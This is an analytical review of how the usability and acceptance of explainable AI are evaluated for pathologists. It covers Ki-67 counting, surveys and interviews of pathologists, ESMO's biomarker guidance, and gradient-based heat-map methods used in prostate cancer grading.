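# Evaluating the usability of explainable AI for pathologists: what acceptance surveys measure and what they miss

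## Whole-slide images, AI explanations and the meaning of usability

Pathologists diagnose disease from thin, stained slices of tissue. Many now read these on a screen instead of through a microscope, using whole-slide images, which are high-resolution scans of entire glass slides. Developers have built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that find tumours, grade cancers or count cells in these scans. Most of these systems are neural networks with millions of adjustable parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a given slide produced a given result. Developers therefore add explanations, meaning anything shown beside an AI output to indicate why the system produced it. The field that designs these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

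An explanation that only its designer understands is of little use in a hospital, so researchers show explanations to pathologists and ask whether they are clear, useful and trustworthy. But a pathologist may give favourable answers about an explanation and still misread it and diagnose no better with it.

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and Lundström (2020), in *Survey of XAI in digital pathology*, give the usual argument for explanations. A pathologist may think a region is probably malignant when the software marks it as a benign tumour. Without an explanation, the pathologist has little basis for deciding whether to accept the software's result. The same survey also warns that powerful explanations can induce too much trust and weaken the critical checking they should support. Some experts doubt that a tool needs to explain each prediction if it has proved itself in clinical trials. Innani, You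 and colleagues (2026) report, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, that 37 specialists convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology made performance and generalisability essential requirements for AI-based biomarkers but only recommended explainability.

### From the slide to a score

*An experimental study of pathologist's navigation patterns in virtual microscopy* (2010) describes two phases in reading a slide. The pathologist first scans it at low magnification to find the areas that matter, then examines those areas more closely. In *The pathologist is not a lonely sailor on the sea*, Mello-Thoms (2011) discussed a small experiment in which four pathologists read six digital slides. They spent about half of their reading time on close examination and the other half panning, zooming and changing the view. Pathologists need both scales because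 the architecture of a gland is visible only at low magnification and the texture of a nucleus only at high magnification. Some tasks, such as looking for a metastasis, may require finding just a handful of cells, and Pocevičiūtė and colleagues point out that healthy tissue can take the longest because the pathologist has to look at all of it.

Whole-slide images often contain billions of pixels, far more than an image network usually processes at once, so software cuts them into square tiles. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, used tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each covering 256 by 256 micrometres of tissue. At that resolution, a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square fills 3.6 billion pixels and yields about 3,400 tiles. The network scores each tile separately. In this study, it estimated how likely each tile was to contain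 normal prostate tissue or one of several patterns of cancer.

Thousands of tile scores are no use to a pathologist until the system combines them. It may simply colour each tile by its score and lay the colours over the slide. It may add up objects, such as cells, that it has found in the tiles. Or it may compute one score for the whole slide, often by attention-based multiple-instance learning. Here the developers label only whole training slides ("cancer", "no cancer") and leave the tiles unlabelled. The network learns to describe each tile *k* by a list of numbers, *h*ₖ, and to give it a weight, *a*ₖ. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The description of a slide with *K* tiles is then the weighted sum

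*z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*h*ₖ (with *k* running up to *K*),

and the network derives the slide's score from *z*. Suppose, to simplify, that each *h* is a single cancer score and that a slide has four tiles scoring 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A plain average gives 0.325. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 the slide scores 0.67, so one suspicious tile can carry the slide, much as it would for a pathologist.

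The model already computes the weights when it makes a prediction, and developers often display them as a coloured map. Innani and colleagues caution that a high weight does not prove that the tile caused the result, and that the weights can reflect the stain or the scanner.

Pathologists see AI output in different forms. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* (2025) lists small overview maps with the highest-ranking tiles, coloured overlays, cell counts and signals of low confidence.

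### Five kinds of explanation for a count of stained nuclei

Ki-67 is a protein that marks dividing cells. The laboratory applies an antibody that turns nuclei containing Ki-67 brown, and the pathologist reports an index, which is the percentage of tumour nuclei that are stained. In breast cancer, this index affects treatment. Regulators in the United States and Canada approved the drug abemaciclib for certain high-risk patients with an index of 20% or more (Dy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments*). Under guidelines, pathologists should count at least 500 tumour cells, but many estimate the index by eye. Out of 500 nuclei, 110 brown ones give an index of 22% and 95 give 19%, so fifteen doubtful nuclei can move a patient across the 20% threshold.

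Software that calculates the Ki-67 index is unusually easy to check. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, require it to mark every tumour nucleus on the slide as positive or negative and to calculate the index from those marks, so a pathologist can look at the marks and disagree with them. Another of their examples, a program that predicts survival in colorectal cancer, is harder to check. It turned out to respond to small groups of tumour cells near fat, a feature that no independent study had yet validated, and there was no accepted count to compare it with. Even with Ki-67, though, the marks don't show why the network identified a nucleus as a tumour cell or a faint brown as a stain. Plass and colleagues use the Ki-67 count to illustrate five kinds of display that address such questions.

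Heat maps, also known as saliency maps, are coloured overlays marking the image areas that a method scores as important to the AI's output. If the software has called a nucleus positive, the colour should ideally be on that nucleus; colour on a pen mark or a fold in the tissue is a bad sign. Some methods use the network's internal gradients, and others hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Plass and colleagues warn that different methods often produce divergent maps of the same image, and that a user who does not know the method's limits can easily be misled. Users can also confuse saliency maps with the results themselves, because some products show both in the same colours. Paige Prostate, a program for finding prostate cancer, displays regions with a high probability of cancer, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026). Red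 on such a map means "probably cancer", whereas red on a saliency map marks an area that mattered to the score, possibly because it looks benign.

Concept attribution measures how much a network's output depends on named properties, such as a nucleus's colour, size or shape, which location alone does not reveal. In one well-known technique, testing with concept activation vectors, a developer collects patches that show a concept, say strong brown staining, and random patches for comparison. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups inside one layer of the network, which gives a direction in that layer towards "browner". The developer then measures how fast the output rises as a case moves in that direction. The results might show that a positive call depends heavily on brownness, somewhat on nuclear area and hardly at all on the neighbouring cells. The technique is attractive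 because pathologists already think in such terms. But somebody has to choose the concepts and find good examples of them, and the technique assumes that a straight boundary separates those examples from the random patches. Innani and colleagues add that a network's version of a concept can drift away from its clinical meaning.

Prototypes show the pathologist what the software treats as typical. The screen displays representative positive and negative nuclei beside the nucleus in question, either real ones from the training images or synthetic ones. This resembles ordinary comparison with reference cases and probably needs little instruction. However, the examples can be no better than the training images, so an artefact that is common in those images may also appear among the prototypes.

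Counterfactuals show how an image would have to differ for the software to give a different result. For the Ki-67 count, the screen might show a nucleus similar to one counted as positive, but in a slightly paler brown and labelled "negative". This is useful because the guidelines count any brown above the background as positive, and a pathologist can compare the two images to judge whether the software uses the same threshold. Convincing counterfactuals are hard to make because an altered image can show tissue that is biologically impossible.

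Trust scores concern how far to rely on a result. Plass and colleagues use the term for an estimate of the network's uncertainty, which the software can show as an overlay on doubtful areas or as a range around the index, such as 18 to 26% around a value of 22%. Innani and colleagues use it more narrowly. Their software finds the training examples most similar to the present case, by the network's internal measure, and checks whether they are close to it and have the same label. They say that such scores are "not explanations in the strict sense", whereas Pocevičiūtė and colleagues treat uncertainty as part of explainability. The narrower sense of "explanation" seems preferable here, because a low score is a reason for the pathologist to look again but doesn't show why the result is doubtful, and a result that rests on an artefact can still score high.

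### Understanding the model and understanding the case

None of these displays proves by itself that a highlighted feature influenced the output. Proving that requires altering the feature and seeing whether the output changes. This distinction is central to the vocabulary that Innani and colleagues proposed in August 2026 on behalf of the computational pathology group of MICCAI, a society for medical image computing. Their review covers more than 100 studies and defines seven terms that researchers tend to mix up. The Ki-67 examples in the table are invented.

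| Term | Meaning | Example for a Ki-67 counter |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A pathologist can follow the model from its structure or direct output, with no added explanation | Every counted nucleus carries a mark |
| Explainability | Faithful and suitable evidence accompanies the output | A heat map accompanies the call on a doubtful nucleus |
| Transparency | The maker discloses enough for others to scrutinise and monitor the system | The manual lists the laboratories and scanners behind the training images |
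| Causal validity | The highlighted feature influences the model's output | Bleaching the brown out of the nucleus changes the call |
| Causability | The explanation helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful causal understanding | The pathologist sees that inflammation has inflated the index |
| Justifiability | A hospital can defend its use of the tool | Validation covers the hospital's own stain and patients |
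| Contestability | Pathologists and patients can challenge or overrule the output | One click removes a wrongly counted cell and records the correction |

An explanation can have either causal validity or causability without the other. If a network bases its prediction on the edge of the slide, a heat map that shows this has causal validity but gives the pathologist no medical insight. A heat map can also highlight a tumour exactly where an expert would, even though the network used something else. Much of the literature discusses the same distinction as one between faithfulness (how far an explanation reflects what drove the model's output) and plausibility (how far it looks right to an expert).

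Holzinger and colleagues coined "causability" in 2019 on the model of "usability". They defined it as the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding, judged by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Plass and colleagues adopt this definition. Innani and colleagues use the term but propose testing it mainly through expert agreement, with pathologists rating whether the explanation matches known tissue features, or researchers comparing the highlighted regions with those that experts have marked. This is a weaker test than the definition calls for, because such agreement measures plausibility rather than understanding. In a test of understanding, pathologists would use the explanation to perform a task, such as predicting the software's result on an altered image or finding the cause of a wrong result.

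### Usability, acceptability, acceptance and benefit

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users reach specified goals with a product in a specified context. It divides effectiveness into accuracy and completeness, and efficiency into time, human effort, money and materials. For a Ki-67 counter, accuracy could be the difference between the reported index and the true one, completeness the share of cases that users finish, and effort the number of wrong marks they have to correct. Of the three components, only satisfaction suits a questionnaire, so a "usability study" that collects only ratings leaves out effectiveness and efficiency.

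The components of usability also affect one another. EMPAIA, a publicly funded project that began in Germany, connected AI programs from several makers to a common slide viewer and gathered comments from the laboratories that tried them. *Joining Forces for Pathology Diagnostics with AI Assistance* (Zerbe, Schwen and colleagues, 2024) reports that users often found it too slow to draw a region and wait for its analysis, so some drew regions too small to give a meaningful result. The project acknowledged that these reports were anecdotal, but a satisfaction score alone would not have shown this problem.

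Acceptability is users' judgement that a tool is agreeable and fit for their work. In *Acceptability of healthcare interventions*, Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2017) developed a general framework for it with seven components: how people feel about an intervention, how much effort it seems to demand, how well it fits their values, how well they understand it, what they must give up for it, how effective they think it is, and how confident they are that they can carry it out. People can form these judgements before or after using the intervention. The ISO standard also includes effectiveness, but in this framework effectiveness is a belief. If a pathologist thinks that an overlay improves the count, that belief adds to the overlay's acceptability even if the count does not improve.

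Acceptance goes further and means being willing to use a tool or actually using it. Diagnostic benefit is a measured improvement in diagnoses, not users' opinion that the tool helps.

Dy and colleagues measured pathologists' opinions of an AI tool, their intention to use it and their accuracy with it. Ninety pathologists estimated the Ki-67 index on ten images of small tissue cores, once unaided and once with an AI overlay that showed positive and negative nuclei and a calculated index. While 84% found the AI's suggestions suitable and 76% believed that it improves accuracy, only 49% intended to use it in their own work. With the AI, the mean error fell from 5.9 to 2.1 percentage points. This improvement is consistent with the majority's belief and looks real, although the main analysis left out 26 respondents who had been wrong by more than 20 points on at least one image.

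It is unclear whether the *explanation* helped, because the pathologists saw the marked nuclei and the finished number together, and the number alone might have helped as much. Excluding the first question, when participants were still learning the software, the median time with AI was 6.4 seconds per image. The images contained about 2,100 tumour cells on average, so few participants can have checked many marks. The tool strongly influenced estimates for one image, which had a true index of 27.8% and a software estimate of 33.9%. The pathologists' mean estimate rose from 19.6% without the tool to 32.3% with it, which was closer to the true value but, like the software's estimate, too high.

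Agreement between pathologists is an even less certain sign of benefit. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (Solass, Desteffani et al., 2026), two pathologists scored 50 breast cancers by eye, then again four weeks later with AI overlays and numerical summaries. Their agreement on Ki-67 rose from 0.74 to 1.00, on an index where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among three medical students with no previous pathology training rose from 0.78 to 0.99. Either more accurate counting or copying the AI's number could produce this pattern. The study cannot separate the two, because it compared the scores with the original clinical reports, which nobody had re-examined. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

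An invented tool shows how far the measures can diverge. A laboratory tries a Ki-67 counter that draws a crisp heat map over brown nuclei. The software has a flaw: it mistakes lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, for tumour cells. One inflamed tumour has 400 tumour nuclei in view, 64 of them brown, which makes a true index of 16%. The software adds 100 lymphocytes, 56 of them brown, and reports 120 out of 500, or 24%. The patient has crossed the 20% line. Twenty pathologists use the tool on 100 cases, with these results:

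| Aspect | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Mean agreement, from 1 to 5, that the tool suits their work | 4.5 |
| Acceptance | Stated willingness to use it | 18 of 20 pathologists |
| Acceptance | Actual use three months later | 30% of suitable cases |
| Usability, with a finished count as the goal | Completion and time | All 100 cases, in one minute each instead of four |
| Causability | Pathologists who can say why the inflamed tumour scored so high | 5 of 20 |
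| Diagnostic benefit | Cases on the correct side of 20% | 79 of 100, against 84 without the tool |

Use of the program declined because it ran outside the laboratory's information system, a complaint that EMPAIA's users made about real programs. The usability result depends on the goal that the researchers specify. If they specify a correct index instead of a finished count, effectiveness drops sharply and the same tool fails. The heat map may still be perfectly faithful, because the network did respond to those brown nuclei. But the map cannot show that some of them belong to the wrong kind of cell, which a set of prototypes might have revealed at a glance.

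An early survey found that pathologists liked some explanations of AI results and misunderstood some. *The explainability paradox* (Evans and colleagues, 2022) used mixed methods, combining numerical and verbal evidence. Manz and colleagues cite it as showing that pathologists prefer visual explanations, which mirror how they think and fit easily into their workflow. Zerbe and colleagues report that participants favoured explanations similar in style and content to those another pathologist would give, and that some mistook the explanations for segmentations, which outline the structures the software has found. Someone who read a Ki-67 heat map this way would think the software had missed any uncoloured nucleus. Plass and colleagues cite the survey to warn that ambiguous explanations can feed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The accounts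 overlap in authorship, since Christian Geißler co-wrote the survey and the papers by Plass and Zerbe. The three papers citing the survey do not give the number of participants who misread the explanations or indicate whether the same people had liked them.

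## General surveys of pathologists' attitudes to AI

Many researchers have surveyed pathologists about AI in general rather than a particular tool, and many respondents had never used an AI tool. Sarwar, Dent and colleagues surveyed 487 pathologists in 54 countries for *Physician perspectives on integration of artificial intelligence into diagnostic pathology* (2019). Most were positive about AI, though some worried that it would displace them. A smaller survey, led from the Netherlands, is more directly relevant to explanations.

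### Understanding "the entire functioning" of an algorithm

Swillens, Nagtegaal and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologists’ first opinions on barriers and facilitators of computational pathology adoption*, put five statements to pathologists and trainees, who could agree, disagree or give no opinion. They advertised the survey twice in the Dutch pathology association's newsletter and e-mailed an international consortium that studies tumour budding (small clusters of cancer cells at a tumour's edge). Seventy people answered, 38 of them in the Netherlands. The response rate is unknown because the paper does not report how many people received the invitations.

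Three of the statements divided the Dutch respondents from the others:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed, Netherlands (38) | Agreed, elsewhere (32) | Agreed, all (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective studies must validate an algorithm before clinical use | 20 (53%) | 30 (94%) | 50 (71%) |
| AI is *the* promise for the future of clinical pathology | 31 (82%) | 16 (50%) | 47 (67%) |
| It is important to understand an algorithm's entire functioning before clinical use | 12 (32%) | 25 (78%) | 37 (53%) |

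The last row is hard to interpret as a measure of the demand for explanations. Taken literally, the statement would rule out every large neural network. Respondents may have been thinking of a heat map beside each result, a list of the laboratories that supplied the training images, or a short course on neural networks. Innani and colleagues would class the heat map as explainability and the list as transparency, and a pathologist could easily want one without the other.

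Many respondents can't have meant understanding an algorithm fully as a strict condition for using it. Sixty-one of the 70 said they would use an algorithm that supported them in cancer diagnosis if they had one now, and 37 thought it important to understand its entire functioning first. At least 28 must therefore have agreed with both statements.

Nationality may not be the reason for the large gap between the Dutch and the other respondents. Swillens and colleagues point out that digital workflows are common in Dutch laboratories, which may explain the more positive views there. The two groups were also recruited differently, one through a professional newsletter and the other through a research consortium. Among those whose type of hospital is known, 16 of 26 Dutch pathologists worked outside academic hospitals, compared with 2 of 14 elsewhere.

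### Two surveys from August 2024

Sughayer, Souan and Tadros (2025), in *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology*, surveyed pathologists in Jordan from 2 to 9 August 2024. They sent 32 questions by WhatsApp to registered pathologists and encouraged them to refer colleagues (snowball sampling). Forty of Jordan's roughly 100 registered pathologists took part.

Most of the questions concerned slide scanners, guidelines and obstacles to going digital. Of the participants, 85% wanted to attend a congress session on digital pathology, 77% named lack of funds as an obstacle, and 37.5% said they used AI platforms. The paper has "user experience" in its title but reports no results on explanations or transparency. Its figures for AI use are inconsistent. It reports that 64.3% of AI users applied AI to research and 46.4% to computer-aided diagnosis, which fits 18 and 13 people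 out of 28, but 37.5% of the 40 participants is only 15 users.

Because the size of the profession is known, we can calculate limits on the true share of AI users. It would be 15% if none of the roughly 60 pathologists who did not answer used AI, and 75% if all of them did. The paper's margin of error of about 12 percentage points assumes a random sample, but Sughayer and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment may have favoured people interested in the subject.

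The Jordanian answers about scanners also show how poorly intentions can predict use. Of those interested in acquiring a scanner, 85% thought they were likely to use it for diagnosis, but 72% of the answers about actual use were "rarely". The two groups are different people, and lack of infrastructure may have held back the second, but a question about intentions doesn't measure that kind of obstacle.

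In the same month, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed pathologists across China in *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*. They again used snowball sampling, starting from a network of hospitals that study cervical cancer. They received 235 questionnaires and could use 224, which they report as a "validity rate" of 95.3%. This rate leaves out everyone who never replied, so it is not a response rate, though a reader could mistake it for one.

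The respondents' main concern was accuracy, with 82% worried that AI could lead to diagnostic errors. Forty-four percent were unsure whether they trusted its results, mostly because they lacked experience with it and did not know how accurate it was. Eighty-five respondents had used AI in pathology, an unusually large number for such surveys. Of these, 98% found it helpful, although 58% had encountered inaccurate diagnoses.

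Before statistical adjustment, average intention to use AI was nearly the same among people who had never used it (3.93 out of 5) and those who had (4.02). After adjustment, the odds of being willing to use AI were about 2.5 times as high among non-users as among users. Experience may make people less willing to use AI, but the adjustment held knowledge and attitudes constant, and using AI probably changes both.

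### Reasons given in interviews

Interviews can show what people mean when they say that they do or do not need to understand an algorithm. King, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, used realist evaluation, in which researchers start with theories about what makes an innovation work, for whom and in what circumstances, and then ask interviewees whether the theories fit their experience. The team took its theories from 101 documents, which it also analysed in *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Three of the four theories included explainable AI, and the fourth was about simple quantitative tasks. According to one of the three, pathologists who understand why the software has picked out certain regions will be confident that it has found all the relevant ones, and will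 look at less of the slide.

King and colleagues interviewed 20 senior pathologists and 5 trainees from five hospital organisations in the north of England, none with experience of AI. They asked what the interviewees thought of AI as a "black box", a system whose inner workings its users cannot see, but did not ask explicitly about explainable AI. Most saw no problem as long as a proper evaluation had shown that the tool was accurate and useful. Several remarked that pathologists are black boxes themselves, since experienced ones may find it hard to say how they reached a diagnosis, and other doctors accept their reports without looking at the slides. Some feared that insisting on explanations would limit what AI could do.

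The team concluded that trust does not depend on explainable AI and removed it from the required features. The question does not fully support this conclusion, because a pathologist who doesn't mind a black box may still find a good explanation useful. The interviewees did want transparency about which data the developers had used to train and test the tool.

The pathologists also worried that if software marks the interesting regions, as heat maps do, a pathologist may look less carefully at the rest of the slide and miss something small. Some therefore wanted to read the slide first and have the AI check it afterwards, but this would lose much of the hoped-for time saving.

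Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating artificial intelligence in pathology*, found similar views in the Netherlands. They invited 45 people at two university hospitals, approached some others directly, and interviewed 24: 15 pathologists, 7 laboratory technicians and 2 computer scientists. The pathologists expected to remain responsible for the diagnosis, but they were not very interested in how algorithms work and cared more about reproducible, validated results. Two compared AI to a telephone, which they used every day without knowing how it worked.

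Others thought an explanation hardly necessary when AI counts dividing cells, but would want one if it diagnosed a complex disease or predicted its course. In their view, the need for explanation grows with the responsibility given to the software and the harm a mistake could do. The quotation illustrating this view seems to come from one of the computer scientists. One pathologist wanted to learn from the explanations, and hoped to ask the software "why do you say this?" and get an answer. A survey item on whether explanations are important would not distinguish this wish from the wish to check a doubtful result.

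Swillens and colleagues followed their survey with 16 interviews, in which participants were less dismissive of the black-box problem. Six described it as a barrier, 11 thought a basic understanding of the algorithms would help, and 10 wanted validation against clinical outcomes. Validation was important in all three sets of interviews, but participants differed over how much else pathologists need.

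Where participants worked may have influenced their answers. All five organisations in the British study belonged to a cooperative that develops AI tools for pathology, and both Dutch hospitals in the study by Drogt and colleagues had their own computer science teams. People who can ask the developers in person may feel less need for on-screen explanations. Half of the interviewees in the study by Swillens and colleagues had helped develop such software, compared with 17% of the survey respondents.

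### Who answers, and what they have in mind

Self-selection can badly distort a survey even when every answer is honest. Suppose a newsletter reaches 400 pathologists, of whom 100 are keen on AI and 300 are indifferent. If 30% of the keen ones and 3% of the indifferent ones reply, the researchers will receive 30 and 9 replies respectively, and will report that 77% of pathologists are keen on AI when the true figure is 25%. More replies from the same newsletter would not correct this. Without knowing how many pathologists a real survey reached, nobody can tell how distorted its results might be. That number is easiest to obtain in a small study of actual users, such as *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, in which 8 of 11 pathologists answered the final survey.

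The choice of respondents also matters. *Computational pathology in 2030*, a study of expert forecasts, criticised earlier surveys for drawing on people with very different backgrounds and levels of experience. In *Awareness and Attitude Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students and Pathology Trainees*, 79% of 394 respondents agreed that AI would revolutionise pathology, and 66% disagreed that their schools or hospitals had taught them about AI. These answers may interest teachers, but they offer little help in choosing between types of explanation, such as heat maps and prototypes.

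When a survey question is about a hypothetical tool, even experienced pathologists have to imagine it, and the researchers' introduction influences what they imagine. Swillens and colleagues began their interviews with a short demonstration video of two algorithms. Ye and colleagues gave respondents a summary of the advantages and limitations of AI before asking about attitudes. Researchers outside pathology went further. For *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, they introduced doctors to explainable AI, with heat maps from research on brain tumours, and then asked whether explainability would build their confidence in AI. It is easy to say yes because the question doesn't mention extra reading time or the risk that the map is wrong, and doctors don't have to choose between an explained tool and a more accurate one.

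Surveys are hard to compare because their wording differs. The German study *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* used a new questionnaire because the researchers knew of no validated one for their purpose. Sughayer and colleagues also wrote their own, and acknowledge that they never tested whether people would answer it consistently.

Pathologists who want an explanation may not use it. In the Ki-67 study by Dy and colleagues, for instance, most pathologists worked too fast to check many of the marked nuclei. Software could record how often pathologists open an optional explanation, how long they look at it and whether they then change the diagnosis. Many of the British interviewees preferred AI that works only when they call it up, so an explanation available on request would suit them, and its use would be easy to count. But frequent use would not prove that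 the explanation had improved the diagnosis.

### Whether to require explanations

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) consulted experts instead of sampling the profession. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* (Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, 2025) describes a Delphi process, in which a panel votes anonymously over several rounds. ESMO's task forces chose 37 experts, including oncologists, pathologists, computer scientists, ethicists and a patient advocate. The panel held four rounds of voting, and consensus required at least 75% agreement. It considered biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease or of response to treatment, such as the Ki-67 index, so its conclusions do not necessarily apply to every program that helps with a diagnosis.

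The panel's own wording on explainability is more specific than Innani and colleagues' summary. The panel says explainability "may not be mandatory" but recommends experiments as "sanity checks" against software that relies on irrelevant features. In one check, developers scramble what the network has learned. If its heat map stays the same, the map does not depend on what the network learned. In another, they cover parts of the image. Performance should fall when they cover the relevant tissue but not when they cover the background. Developers can run these checks without showing pathologists a heat map, so in recommending them the panel is not endorsing explanations as a feature for users.

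The panel's firm requirements are about evidence of performance, and they are stricter when the stakes are higher. For software that measures an established biomarker, developers must compare its results with those of at least two experts who know neither the AI's results nor each other's. Software that predicts who will respond to a new treatment needs a prospective clinical trial.

Several arguments support leaving explanations optional. Innani and colleagues cite Ghassemi and colleagues for the view that current explanation methods often give false hope when doctors apply them to decisions about individual patients. *Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into colorectal cancer reporting* discusses whether to strive for explainability at all or simply learn from the black box. Requiring explanations could also exclude an accurate tool in favour of a worse one with a persuasive display.

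On the other side, Innani and colleagues' review, *Computational pathology in the age of artificial intelligence*, calls trust and transparency indispensable for justifying medical decisions and satisfying regulators. They do not think explanations are always necessary, but consider them a strong contributor to trust, especially while a tool is new and the decisions are serious. They note that most current models lack the years of validation behind established medical devices. Conde, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *A Boveri perspective on cancer biomarker testing using artificial intelligence*, argue that lack of trust is slowing the adoption of AI that predicts genetic changes from tissue images. They hypothesise that better explanations, based on standardised descriptions of tissue features, could help. The two camps overlap, since Jana Lipkova co-authored both the ESMO paper and the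 review by Innani and colleagues, and Fernando Lopez-Rios co-authored both the ESMO paper and the one by Conde and colleagues.

The ESMO panel's priorities seem right for deciding whether a hospital should adopt a tool, because a convincing heat map cannot make up for poor accuracy. The comparison with a telephone is less convincing once the tool is in use, because a telephone's failures are usually obvious, whereas a wrong Ki-67 index looks just like a correct one. Validation can establish that a program is wrong in 5% of cases, but a pathologist with one slide on the screen needs to know whether that slide is one of them. An explanation could help if it looked different when the program was wrong and pathologists noticed the difference.

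## Five heat-map methods rated for prostate cancer grading in Augsburg

Manz and colleagues built a program that grades prostate cancer and showed its results with five kinds of heat map, so pathologists could rate explanations they had seen rather than imagined. All 15 pathologists at the University Hospital of Augsburg, in Germany, took part, so the self-selection that weakens most general surveys can't have skewed the results for this department. The researchers conclude cautiously that such methods can raise acceptance of AI, but their data support only the narrower claim that these pathologists preferred maps that mark broad regions to maps that mark single pixels.

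### Gleason grading and the tile classifier

Gleason grading, which dates from 1966, classifies prostate cancer by how it grows. Pathologists now use three of the five original patterns. In pattern 3 the cancer still forms separate glands, in pattern 4 the glands are fused or poorly formed, and in pattern 5 hardly any glands remain. The pathologist adds two of these numbers, starting with the most common pattern, to get a Gleason score such as 3 + 4 = 7. The boundary between patterns 3 and 4 matters to patients because doctors can often monitor a cancer that is entirely pattern 3 instead of treating it immediately. Pathologists frequently disagree about grades, and Manz and colleagues cite studies that found mostly only fair to moderate agreement.

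To train the program, a junior pathologist supervised by a senior one outlined normal tissue, the three cancer patterns and various artefacts on 369 slides from 93 cases. According to *DeepGleason* (Müller, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from largely the same team, software cut these slides into tiles and assigned a tile to a class if that class covered more than half of it. It then shrank each tile from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side to fit the network. Of the final 34,264 tiles, about 58% showed artefacts, mainly distortions that sponges leave in the tissue during processing, and only 984 (2.9%) showed pattern 3.

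The ResNeXt101 network that Manz and colleagues used reached an accuracy of 98.2% on test tiles. But accuracy can be high even when a network fails on a rare class, since a program that never identified pattern 3 would still be right about its presence or absence in 97% of the tiles. The F1 score is more revealing because it combines the share of a program's calls that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. It averaged 0.756 over the classes. Müller and colleagues trained the same type of network in a separate run and report F1 scores of 0.91 for normal tissue, 0.74 for pattern 5, 0.69 for pattern 4 and 0.52 for pattern 3. A companion paper, *Assessing the Performance of Deep Learning for Automated Gleason Grading* (Müller, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), reports that the network separated pattern 3 from the two higher patterns with a sensitivity of 89% but a specificity of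 only 67%. So this kind of network is weakest near the boundary between pattern 3 and the higher patterns, where a pathologist would most want to know the reason for a call.

### How the five methods compute a heat map

All five methods rely on gradients. A gradient measures how fast the network's score for a class, such as pattern 4, would rise with a small increase in one pixel of the image or one number inside the network. The methods differ in where they take the gradient and how they use it.

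Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, takes it late in the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, which holds many small grids called feature maps. Each feature map responds to some visual pattern and still records roughly where in the image the pattern lies. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map *k* a weight, which is the average gradient over the map's *Z* cells:

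*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *y* is the score for the chosen class, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and the sum runs over all cells. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and replaces any negative total with zero:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁(*i*, *j*) + *w*₂*A*₂(*i*, *j*) + …)

Suppose one feature map responds to fused glands and another to separate glands, and their weights for pattern 4 are 0.5 and −0.3. A grid cell with values of 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37, so the heat map highlights it. A grid cell with values of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.05 − 0.27 = −0.22, which becomes zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because such values probably belong to other classes. The map is coarse because the last layer of a ResNeXt101 is a grid of only 7 by 7 for a tile of 224 pixels a side. Each grid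 cell is about 37 micrometres wide, several times the width of a typical nucleus. The software stretches this grid over the tile, which produces soft blobs.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, set out to correct a weakness of the plain average. They imagine three features on a grid of 80 cells, present in 15, 4 and 2 cells, with a gradient of 1 wherever the feature is present. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest almost vanishes from the map although it matters just as much per cell. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives each cell its own coefficient, *α*:

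*w*ₖ = Σ *α*ₖ(*i*, *j*) × max(0, ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

The coefficient is *y*″/(2*y*″ + *S* × *y*‴), where *y*″ and *y*‴ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to that cell and *S* is the sum of the feature map. In the simplified example, suitable coefficients give all three features a weight of 1. This equal weighting should suit prostate tissue, where one tile may contain several glands with the same pattern but different sizes.

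The other three methods follow the gradient back to the pixels. Manz and colleagues built their system with AUCMEDI, an open-source framework for classifying medical images, whose published code shows the steps. The simplest method is the plain saliency map. AUCMEDI's *SaliencyMap* computes the gradient of the class output with respect to each pixel's red, green and blue values and keeps the largest of the three. AUCMEDI's guided backpropagation does the same, but passes the gradient back through a unit of the network only if the unit was active and the gradient there is positive. This removes much of the noise and leaves edges and small shapes.

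Integrated gradients compares the image with a blank one, usually black. The software fades the real image in over 50 steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the real pixel *x* and the blank pixel *x*₀:

attribution = (*x* − *x*₀) × average gradient between *x*₀ and *x*

The method has a firmer mathematical basis than the others, but with a black baseline it gives dark pixels a small multiplier. This is awkward for tissue, where nuclei are among the darkest objects.

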